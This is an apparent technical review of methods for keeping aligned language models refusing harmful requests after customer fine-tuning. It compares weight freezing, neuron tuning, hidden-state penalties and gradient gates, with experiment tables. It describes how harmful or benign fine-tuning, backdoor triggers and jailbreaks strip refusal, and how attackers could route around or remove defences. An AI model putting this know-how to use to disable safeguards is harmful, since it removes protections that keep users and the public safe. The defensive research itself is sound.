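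That comparison gives only a rough location, so a second step adjusts the boundaries. It relies on over-rejection, the tendency of aligned models to refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as "How to kill the process?" The researchers multiply the weights in a candidate band by a factor slightly above one and count how many harmless questions the model refuses. If adding a layer to the band increases the number of refusals, the layer belongs in it. If the number falls, the extra layer is diluting the effect.

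Gahyun Baek's seminar presentation on the method, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, lists the resulting bands as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Each band covers about a sixth to a third of the model's layers, so SPPFT freezes far more than the few per cent that the scoring methods select. That should make it a stronger constraint, provided that training the other layers is enough for the customer's task.

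The conference version of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that SPPFT preserves safety significantly better than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation. The first version, from August 2024, describes the threat as normal data and "non-malicious backdoor data", meaning examples that contain nothing harmful but make the model comply when a trigger appears. Baek also lists openly harmful data among the scenarios, and notes that the tests used few models and a small dataset of 721 items. Lee and colleagues point out that none of the tests involved an attacker who knew which layers were frozen.

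### Strengthening refusal before the customer arrives

A provider can also train the safety-relevant part in advance. Zhao and colleagues introduced safety-neuron tuning (SN-Tune), which trains only the safety neurons and freezes the rest of the model. One pass through 50 documents in which the model refuses harmful questions took about two minutes on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and three jailbreak methods (ways of wording a request to get past refusal), fell from 65.5% to 2.0% on that model and from 70.8% to 4.5% on Mistral-7B. The training didn't reduce general ability. The method also worked on pretrained models with no safety training, and lowered Llama-2-7B's rate from 98.8% to 5.3%.

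This is strong evidence that refusal can depend on a small part of a model. With plain SN-Tune, however, refusal mostly did not survive further training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's maths problems, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 41% without any preparation and to 38% with SN-Tune.

Their explanation is that maths training also changes "foundation neurons", which the model needs for ordinary text, and some of these are safety neurons too. The robust variant, RSN-Tune, therefore uses Wikipedia articles to identify the foundation neurons and strengthens refusal by training only the safety neurons outside that group. Maths training should then change these neurons less.

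| Attack success rate | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before maths training | 0% | 36% |
| After, with no preparation | 41% | 79% |
| After, with SN-Tune | 38% | 72% |
| After, with RSN-Tune | 26% | 41% |

Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same in every case. RSN-Tune clearly helped, but a model that had refused every test request still failed to refuse a quarter of them after training on harmless maths. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons. The method also leaves every weight free to change during the customer's training, so it wouldn't stop someone from deliberately undoing the protection.

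### Freezing combinations of weights

Overlap may be partly a matter of how one describes the weights. Suppose refusal depends on the sum w₁ + w₂ and a customer's task depends on the difference w₁ − w₂. Both weights matter for both purposes. Freezing w₁ leaves w₂ free, and any change to w₂ alters the sum. Freezing both protects refusal but makes the task impossible to learn. Now describe the same two weights by

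s = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and d = (w₁ − w₂)/√2

The defender can freeze s and leave d free. Refusal can't change, and the customer can still learn the whole task.

WSR-Tune, the latest method in this line, applies the idea to real weight matrices. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, run harmful prompts and refusals through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer. They find the main directions in which those inputs vary, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and rewrite the layer's weights as

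W̃ = WU

Each entry of W̃ combines a whole row of the original weights. The program then freezes the entries with the largest gradients on the safety data and trains the rest. In terms of the original weights, this is a kind of projection.

On a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, harmless task training for three epochs gave these attack success rates, averaged over plain requests and three jailbreak methods:

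| What is frozen | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of the combined weights (WSR-Tune) | 14.7% |

Freezing located weights helps with harmless data, and most of the benefit comes from the first 30%. Freezing a tenth of the weights in the new coordinates did better than freezing half in the old ones.

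On Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose refusals were stronger to begin with, the change of coordinates mattered less. The rate was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 9.2% with an ordinary freeze of important weights and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Accuracy on GSM8K was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. The ordinary freeze achieved more than four-fifths of WSR-Tune's reduction in the rate, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

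Freezing only 1% of the combined weights gave a rate of 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%. This could mean that WSR-Tune has concentrated the safety-relevant information in a tiny part of the matrix, as the second view predicts. But the change of coordinates might itself explain part of the result. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size for each coordinate separately, so training on the same data can produce a different model when the coordinates change. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The researchers also chose a separate learning rate for each method, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

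WSR-Tune had less room to improve safety in newer models. It lowered the attack success rate from 9.3% to 5.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.6% to 2.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.4% to 5.0% on Gemma-2-9B. The averages also depend heavily on jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model still refused plain harmful requests even with the worst-scoring method, and the methods differed only in how well the model resisted disguised ones.

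That worst-scoring method was SN-Tune, at 27.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, SN-Tune and RSN-Tune both ended above 54%, far worse than training with no defence at all. However, Kim, Won and colleagues may not have tested the original SN-Tune procedure. They describe SN-Tune as freezing safety neurons, whereas the original trains them beforehand and freezes nothing afterwards.

### Why closing the nearest route may be enough

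The positive results all come mainly from customers who aren't trying to remove refusal, which is the basis for the view's best reply to Lu and colleagues. Their argument assumes training data that reward harmful answers, so that gradient descent continues until it finds a way around the frozen weights. The data from a customer who wants a maths tutor don't reward harmful answers. Refusal weakens as a side effect, because the quickest way to improve at maths happens to change weights that refusal needs. Once those are frozen, the model improves at maths some other way, and nothing in the training rewards finding a new route to harmful answers.

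A model with two weights makes the difference plain. Let a and b both start at zero, and suppose the model refuses while

R = 1 − 3a − 0.2b

is positive. The customer's task needs a + b to equal 1, and an attacker wants R to equal −1. The defender can freeze a, the weight that matters most for refusal.

| Training data | Free weights | Final a | Final b | Final R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's task | a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
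| Customer's task | b only | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Attack | a and b | 0.66 | 0.04 | −1 |
| Attack | b only | 0 | 10 | −1 |

Without the freeze, the customer's fine-tuning accidentally destroys refusal. The freeze prevents this, and the model learns the customer's task just as well. The attacker succeeds either way, but the freeze makes the attack move the weights 15 times as far and take about 226 times as many steps. So other weight changes that remove refusal can remain possible even if an ordinary customer's fine-tuning never makes them.

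The reply also applies to a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by mistake. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and trained an adapter on 100 examples, five of them harmful. The model learnt the task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before training. However, the method froze more than half the layers, and it stopped working when a larger share of the examples was harmful.

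The reply applies only to the extent that a model's willingness to refuse doesn't affect its loss on harmless data. This is nearly true of maths problems, where training rewards correct sums. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, maths training usually did refusal little harm, so a defence tested only on maths may not have been tested hard. It is less true of Alpaca, because a model can lower its loss on helpful answers to everyday instructions by becoming more willing to do whatever it is told. Training on Alpaca can therefore reduce refusal even though none of the examples is harmful. When Wei and colleagues froze their own top-scoring weights during Alpaca training, the freeze helped only against the smallest dataset. A provider can thus expect more from protecting a located set of parameters if its customers bring narrow tasks than if they bring general instruction data.

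## View three: constrain the final hidden state, which every output depends on

Freezing located weights works best when nothing in the training data rewards harmful answers. Constraining the final hidden state, h, is meant to work even when something does. A model has many spare pathways through its thousands of attention heads and neurons, but they can change the next token only by changing h. If h stays the same, so do the probabilities of all possible next tokens, even if the weights that produced h have changed.

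### From the hidden state to the next token

The score of each token t is h · wₜ, where h is the final hidden state and wₜ is the token's vector. For example, if the only two tokens are "Sorry", with the vector (1, 0), and "Sure", with the vector (0, 1), and h is (3, 1) at the end of a harmful request, then "Sorry" scores 3 and "Sure" scores 1. The softmax therefore gives "Sorry" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

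Many combinations of internal contributions add up to the same h. One model might produce it as (2, 0) + (1, 1) and another as (−4, 6) + (7, −5). The weights behind these sums can be completely different, but the scores are identical. "Sure" can overtake "Sorry" only if h itself moves, and there is a limit to how much a given movement can do:

change in the gap between two scores ≤ ‖Δh‖ × ‖w₁ − w₂‖

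Here the gap is 2 and the distance between the two token vectors is √2, so any constraint that limits h's movement to less than 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 guarantees that "Sorry" stays ahead. The advantage over a distance limit on the weights is that this threshold doesn't depend on the number of weights. With a limit on the weights, the safe radius shrinks as the number of paths grows.

The guarantee holds only if the token vectors stay fixed. If training could change the vector for "Sure" to (1, 1), its score would rise to 4 even with h unchanged. The guarantee also covers only one position in one prompt, and most doubts about this view come from that limit.

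### Safety Bottleneck Regularization

Lu and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). It has four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the aligned model on a few harmful questions, called anchors, and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each prompt.
2. At each training step, the program calculates the usual loss on the user's data.
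3. It also runs the current model on the anchors and measures how far each state has moved from the stored one.
4. It adds the average squared distance to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ, and updates the weights to lower the total.

For K anchors x₁ to x_K, the total loss is

L(θ) + (λ/K) Σ ‖h_θ(xₖ) − h_θ₀(xₖ)‖²

The provider doesn't have to inspect the user's data or recognise the harmful examples in it. With eight anchors, training took about 7% longer.

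SBR is a penalty, not a firm limit, so its strength matters. Suppose that training in the two-token example pushes h directly towards "Sure". With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when h has moved by about 2.05, and the probability of "Sorry" falls to 29%. With λ = 50, h moves by only 0.012 and the probability stays at 88%. Lu and colleagues used 50 in their main experiments and found that 5 or less gave too little protection. (The penalty on activation drift that failed in their earlier stress test had a strength of only 0.5.)

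SBR was tested on the same mixtures of 10% harmful and 90% ordinary data that Lisa, Vaccine and Booster had failed to defend against. Across the four tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had an average Harmful Score of 5.68 with SBR and 70.7 without a defence. Average task accuracy was almost the same, at 78.2% with SBR and 78.1% without.

A single anchor worked almost as well as eight, lowering the Harmful Score on the film-review task from 67.8 to about 6, compared with 5.8 for eight. Randomly chosen anchors were good enough. The score stayed below 10 over the 50 epochs of training that had weakened the other defences. When 30% of the training data was harmful, the scores were 7.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, 6.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 on Gemma-1.1-7B.

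In the backdoor test, half of the harmful questions in the training data carried a trigger word and had harmful answers, while the other half had no trigger and had refusals. Without a defence, the model's Harmful Score was 3.2 on requests without the trigger and 65.7 on requests with it. With SBR, the scores were 1.8 and 4.7. This test was harder in one respect, because none of the anchors contained the trigger. Training could in principle have left the anchor states alone and changed only the states of triggered prompts. That didn't happen, which is good evidence that the penalty also affects prompts other than the anchors.

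### The layer sweep

To find out whether the position of the penalty matters, Lu and colleagues applied it to other layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time:

| Layer with the penalty | Harmful Score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8 |
| 2 | 76.8 |
| 30 | 55.9 |
| 32 (the last) | 5.8 |

They tried the penalty at every second layer, and the score stayed above 50 at all of them except the last. Their explanation is that the layers above the penalty rebuild the harmful answer, but less well as fewer of them remain. If so, two layers out of 32 are nearly enough to rebuild it. This is the most direct evidence in their work for rerouting, because the penalty works only at the last layer.

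Attention gives fine-tuning a second way round the penalty, which constrains only the state at the last token of the prompt. With the penalty at layer 30, the states at earlier tokens can still change, and attention heads in layers 31 and 32 can carry those changes to the last token. Some of the harmful change may therefore come from earlier tokens, without the last two layers having to produce it themselves. Applying the penalty to every token of the prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

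The sweep also may not have constrained every layer equally. Residual stream vectors tend to get longer as layers add to them, so the same squared distance is a larger proportional change at layer 2 than at layer 30. A penalty of fixed strength is therefore proportionally looser at the early layers. This probably matters less at layer 30, but a fairer sweep would adjust the penalty's strength to the typical length of the vectors at each layer.

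### The rest of the answer

An answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each chosen from its own final hidden state. SBR constrains the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, which determines only the first token, so the formula doesn't prevent later tokens from changing.

The first few tokens of an answer strongly influence whether a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the pretrained version, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and a model learns this from ordinary writing. When the researchers instead started the chat model's answer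 with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time.

Other work also suggests that the boundary between prompt and answer matters for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the clearest internal sign that a model has recognised a harmful request appears at the special tokens that open the assistant's turn, rather than in the answer. A chat model's prompt normally ends with those tokens, so SBR acts close to that signal. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that safety drops sharply in reasoning models at the first position of the response, and that a trained safety token works much better there than at the front of the prompt.

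*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of safety-tuned Llama 3 models from 0% to 60–86%, while two other recently learnt abilities declined much less. It attributes the difference to a fragile routing mechanism on the output side. That explanation would favour a constraint near the output, although a larger loss of safety doesn't by itself show where in the model the damage occurred.

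However, the first token doesn't always determine whether the rest of the response is a refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, researchers fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples without a defence and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the probability of opening with a refusal was still above 90%, but in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Harmful training had evidently weakened the model's tendency to finish a refusal, which SBR relies on but doesn't protect.

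The same researchers built their own version of SBR and tested it on five models under harsher conditions than Lu and colleagues had used. All 300 training examples were harmful, and the learning rate was twenty times as high. Averaged over three sets of requests for malicious code, the attack success rate was 52% before fine-tuning, 95% after fine-tuning without a defence and 73% with SBR, so SBR prevented about half of the increase. On one of the three sets, SBR lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 48% but did not lower it for Mistral-7B, which ended at 97%.

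These researchers were proposing a rival method, so they had little reason to tune SBR carefully, and they didn't try to reproduce the original test. Still, one of their other experiments suggests that the weakness is real. When they directly anchored the first token's probabilities on eight harmful prompts, the attack success rate averaged 72%. This is close to SBR's 73%, as expected if constraining the last prompt state mainly protects the first token, although the two methods' results differed greatly on some models. When they also trained the model to complete a full refusal on those eight prompts, the rate fell to 23%.

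A provider could instead extend safety training to later tokens in the answer before customers fine-tune the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. Training on later tokens doesn't by itself stop harmful fine-tuning, though. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which cut the success of the five-token trick from 42% to 3%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, their model still gave harmful answers to 55% of requests, compared with 89% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

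### Constraining the first output tokens

The nearest alternative to SBR also works at the output, but it limits the tokens in the user's own training data instead of the hidden states of chosen prompts. Qi and colleagues noticed that harmful fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the first few answer tokens most. Their method compares the model with the aligned original at every token. If training has made a token k times as likely as it was in the original, the method multiplies that token's gradient by

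2/(1 + k^β)

At the start k is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the multiplier is 0.02 for β = 2 and 0.89 for β = 0.1. A large β almost stops training from raising the token's probability further, while a small β has little effect. The paper uses a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

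The table gives their results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, including a version with β = 2 at every position:

| Result after fine-tuning | No constraint | First five tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, harmful training data | 88.9% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, backdoor with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, maths training data | 41.7% | 37.4% | 2.1% |

The model scored 25.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so the constraint on the first five tokens lost about a quarter of the accuracy that maths training adds. Constraining every token strongly was safest, but it left the model far worse at maths than before fine-tuning. The loss varies by model, and Gemma-1.1-7B lost no accuracy on GSM8K. The protection also depends on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this, the rate of harmful answers was 29.1% instead of 4.6%, because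 the constraint has no effect until the probabilities have begun to change.

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) compares the model with two reference models instead of one, which allows the same constraint strength at every position. A stronger constraint still improves safety but slightly lowers accuracy on GSM8K.

In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, constraining first tokens gave an average Harmful Score of 25.1 and task accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 5.7 and 78.2% for SBR. Most of the average loss in accuracy came from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, where the score fell from 43.9% to 33.6% on only 105 questions. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to classification tasks, where the whole answer is a single token and so falls under the constraint, but those tasks lost about 1.5 points each. On GSM8K the constrained model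 did better than the unconstrained one.

The two methods fail in different circumstances. SBR acts only through the anchors, not on the user's examples, so it reduces accuracy very little, but it relies on the anchors being similar enough to the user's training data. The token constraint applies to every example the user submits, including harmful ones unlike anything the provider expected, but it also interferes with harmless answers that need an unusual opening.

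### Unfamiliar requests and informed attackers

Lu and colleagues measured how far the final hidden states of other prompts were from the anchor's in the aligned model, to explain why one anchor can be enough. The anchor was a question about making a bomb. The average squared distance was about 2.5 for 100 other harmful prompts and 6.8 for 100 harmless ones. The harmful prompts stayed close together after harmful fine-tuning with SBR. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful requests share a small region of the hidden-state space, so constraining one point in it also stabilises the rest.

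The harmless prompts in this test were film reviews to classify, while the anchor and most of the harmful prompts were short questions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this difference in form rather than the difference in purpose. Harmless questions containing alarming words would be a better comparison, as would harmful requests in other forms, such as long documents or code. The attacker's questions and the pool of anchors also shared some subjects, including bombs, drugs and theft.

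Training can also make two prompts' hidden states diverge, even if the states were similar at first. The backdoor result suggests that this doesn't happen easily, at least with one trigger word and 20 epochs.

None of these experiments tested SBR against an attacker who knew how it worked. The simulated attacker simply trained on a dataset with ordinary harmful examples mixed in. A provider that sells fine-tuning to the public has to expect some users to learn about the defence and write their data to get round it. *GradShield* (2026), which filters harmful examples out of the training data, includes a modest test of this kind. Its detector relies partly on how answers begin, so the researchers rewrote the openings of the harmful answers to mislead it. The attack success rate was 7% with the filter and 100% without it. SBR needs at least a comparable test, starting with the gap between the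 first token and the rest of the answer.

### When the user has the weights

SBR, like any penalty applied during training, gives no protection once a user has the weights. Lu and colleagues claim protection only for models that the provider hosts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to extend the idea to released models by acting on the gradient that passes back through the final hidden state. Every layer affects the next token only through this state, so the gradient from a next-token error must pass back through it to reach those layers. Blocking the gradient there on harmful examples would prevent all the layers below from learning from them.

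They place a small fixed component after the last layer. To build it, the provider runs harmful examples through the model and looks for directions that their final hidden states hardly use. A matrix W keeps only the part of a state that lies in those directions, and the ratio

r(h) = ‖hW‖/‖h‖

measures how large that part is. If harmful states lie almost entirely along the first of two axes, W keeps the second coordinate. A harmful state of (3, 0.01) has a ratio of 0.003, and a harmless one of (2, 1) has a ratio of 0.45. When the ratio is below a threshold, the component sets the gradient to zero.

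In theory, the component multiplies h by the number hWhᵀ, which makes the gradient nearly vanish when hW is close to zero. An adapter then reverses the multiplication so that the model's answers stay the same. But if the two operations together leave h unchanged, then in exact arithmetic they leave the gradient unchanged too. In the experiments, the blocking comes from the explicit threshold.

Huang and colleagues built protected versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B for three collections of harmful examples, then fine-tuned the last five layers on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate didn't change in any of the six cases. Without protection, it rose in all six, for instance from 1% to 74% for Llama on JailbreakBench.

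The set-up nearly guarantees this result. The provider's reference data included the attacker's training examples, and Huang and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block all of them, which left no gradient to change the weights. The experiment confirms that the gate works on known examples, but not that it would stop an attacker with new ones. However, the researchers did find that harmful examples left out of the construction tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones.

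The gate can also block harmless examples. On JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, it let through the gradients of all harmless examples. On BeaverTails, where harmful and harmless examples are harder to tell apart, it let through only 79% for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so a customer with similar data would lose up to a third of their harmless examples. Adding more harmful examples makes the separation harder, because their states use more of the available directions. The exact version of the method ran out of unused directions after 13 to 91 harmful examples. An approximate version for Qwen still let through all harmless examples with about 200 harmful examples, but only a little over 60% with 500.

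The gate itself is fixed, but it can also fail if other training changes the layers that feed it and so moves the hidden states. Huang and colleagues continued training the protected Qwen model on data unlike the reference set, at three learning rates. At the lowest rate, the gate's behaviour hardly changed. At the middle rate, it still blocked all the harmful samples but let through only 59% of the harmless ones. At the highest rate, it blocked none of the harmful samples.

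The most serious limit is in the threat model, where Huang and colleagues assume that the user can train most of the weights but can't delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. Someone who downloads an ordinary open model can do all of these things. The component is designed to have almost no effect on the model's answers, so the model would work about as well without it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a provider could encrypt the component or merge it with neighbouring layers so that removing it would damage the model, but they have made only a preliminary attempt at merging.

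## Does freezing the located weights hold when training is repeated?

In 2024, Wei and colleagues froze the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat with the highest safety scores, which are the ones refusal seems to depend on. They then fine-tuned the other weights on everyday examples from Alpaca and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
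|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the damage from fine-tuning on ten examples. With 100 examples, the same freeze lowered the rate by only five percentage points, which could be chance given so few test requests.

None of the training examples was harmful, but Alpaca trains a model to follow instructions, which probably explains much of the failure. The ordinary freezes that Kim and colleagues tried on harmless tasks did much better. Wei and colleagues' score favours large weights, so it may also have left some sensitive small ones trainable. They didn't try freezing an equal number of other weights, so the benefit with ten examples may come from training less of the model.

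Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, but they didn't look inside the fine-tuned models to check.

### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues used harmful training data, added the missing control and examined the models' internals. They tested six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on Llama), OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. With nothing frozen, LoRA training on 100 harmful requests and answers reduced refusal from at least 91% to at most 6%.

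They then used activation patching to find where the damage was. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original's at every token of the prompt and answer. The patched model therefore behaves like one with original layers up to that layer and fine-tuned layers after it. If it refuses, the fine-tuned upper layers can still produce a refusal when they receive undamaged input.

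Refusal came back abruptly as Lee and colleagues moved the patch to higher layers. In Llama-3.1-8B (layers 0 to 31), patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, while patching at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%. They define the transition depth as the first measured layer where refusal reaches half the rate produced by patching the last layer. Refusal has to return by the last layer, because patching there reproduces the original model's choices. The patch also had to come from a suitable prompt. On Llama, states taken from a harmless prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of requests at any layer tested.

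Freezing the layers up to the transition depth may not protect refusal, even if patching those layers restores it. Patching undoes changes after training has finished, whereas freezing alters what training does. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a refusal score from 1 to −1, with the lower layers responsible for 1.6 of the fall and the upper layers for 0.4. Patching the lower layers brings the score back to 0.6, and the model refuses. But if a provider freezes the lower layers before fine-tuning, training can keep changing the upper layers until they produce the whole fall of 2.

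### Freezing every layer up to that depth

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to roughly the transition depth and repeated the harmful training. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model instead. The ranges below cover three runs with different random seeds, and "harmful" means that Llama-Guard rated the answer unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after, with freeze | Harmful, no freeze | Harmful, with freeze | Harmful, control |
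|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

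Refusal collapsed as completely as it had without the freeze, even in Yi, where only eight layers could change. This strongly supports the claim that training can get round a freeze of located layers. The attack requires no skill. The attacker in this experiment knew which layers were frozen, but a user who knew nothing about the freeze could upload the same data, and the provider's training program would adjust the remaining layers.

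The freeze did make the answers less harmful, by a few points on Llama and by much more on OLMo-2-13B. The control had little or no such effect on most models, so it matters which layers a provider freezes. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated safe despite having no recognisable refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked to write a program that steals a company's data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that this was highly illegal and unethical, which is of no use to an attacker.

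Full fine-tuning of Llama gave a similar result. With the lower 18 layers frozen, refusal still fell to 0–1%, but the rate of harmful answers was 67–85%, compared with 96–98% when no layers were frozen. The partly frozen model fitted the harmful training examples just as well as the unrestricted one, with a final loss of 0.14 to 0.16 compared with 0.13 to 0.17. The trainable layers evidently had enough capacity to learn the examples, but what they learned may have carried over less well to new requests.

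The frozen region didn't always cover the damage it was meant to. In some unrestricted runs of OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the transition was one or two layers above the boundary that Lee and colleagues later used. On Llama, which they checked most closely, the freeze failed even though the boundary was above the transition in every run.

### Where the damage moved

To see how training had got round the freeze, Lee and colleagues patched the new models too. On Llama-3.1-8B they tried five boundaries:

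| Frozen layers | Transition depth in the three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0 to 27 | 30 or above |

With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition can't be lower than layer 18, because frozen layers are identical in the original and fine-tuned models and patching them changes nothing. Some upward movement was therefore unavoidable, but the transition moved about ten layers beyond that. Patching at layer 24 barely restored refusal, even though it undid every change up to there, so the changes in the last seven layers were enough to remove refusal by themselves. In the unrestricted model, the changes in the last 16 layers hadn't been enough. Training therefore changed the upper layers in a different way when it couldn't change the lower ones, which is the clearest evidence of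 rerouting in any of the freezing experiments.

Patching in the opposite direction supports this. When Lee and colleagues inserted the restricted model's state into the original Llama at layer 28, refusal fell from 93–95% to zero. Inserting a state from a model with harmless fine-tuning left refusal at 78–85%.

The transition shifted less in the other five models. It was two layers above the boundary in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi and four to nine in Qwen. Refusal still collapsed in all five, so a freeze can fail even when the damage moves only slightly.

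The changes to the weights also got smaller overall. When Llama could train only its last four layers, each trainable matrix moved 1.57 times as far as in the unrestricted run, but the total distance was only 0.55 times as large. A provider watching total distance would have seen less movement from the attack that got round the freeze. (The simple model of many equal paths predicts a longer total update, but it assumes that training stops as soon as refusal fails. These runs trained for a fixed number of epochs.)

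The transition depth also doesn't mark where a model produces refusals. Refusal depends on a particular direction in the residual stream, and Lee and colleagues looked for the last layers that write to it in four of the original models. Those layers were above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two. Deleting the direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal, so refusal still depends on it at the end of the model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to put a constraint near the output.

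Which components are important can also change during ordinary training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while fully fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task the model could already do well, and the attention components changed more than the MLP ones. The weights identified as important before training may therefore not be the important ones afterwards. However, none of the tasks involved refusal, and circuit searches are unstable enough that some of the apparent change could be noise.

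### The published SPPFT bands

Lee and colleagues also froze the published SPPFT bands of middle layers, in case they had previously frozen the wrong ones. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, using full fine-tuning as SPPFT does. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, compared with at least 93% before training.

Freezing a control band of the same width higher in the model gave nearly the same refusal rates as freezing the published band. On Gemma-2B, the published band did best, with refusal rates of 12% to 19%, compared with 4% to 15% for the control band and 1% to 9% with nothing frozen. On Llama-2-7B, the control band did slightly better than the published one.

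This shows that SPPFT's original results, which came from ordinary instruction data and backdoor data, don't extend to training on openly harmful examples, though it doesn't contradict them. Freezing only a middle band of layers has another weakness, because the lowest layers can still change. When Lee and colleagues trained only the first four layers of their six main models, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 32%, and most of the answers were harmful.

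### Small doses and few trainable layers

The freeze worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. Lee and colleagues compared refusal rates at doses that were still large enough to remove refusal from an unprotected model:

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
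| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze preserved nearly all refusals, while freezing the same number of layers elsewhere preserved far fewer. This is the best evidence that locating the damage can help a defender. On Yi, freezing layers elsewhere worked almost as well, so the benefit there may have little to do with location. OLMo-2-13B couldn't be compared, because training on five or ten examples didn't remove its refusals even without a freeze. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

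Mixed data gave a similar result. The freeze that protected Llama when five of its 100 training examples were harmful failed at higher shares:

| Harmful share | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, freeze | Refusal, control | Harmful answers, no freeze | Harmful answers, freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
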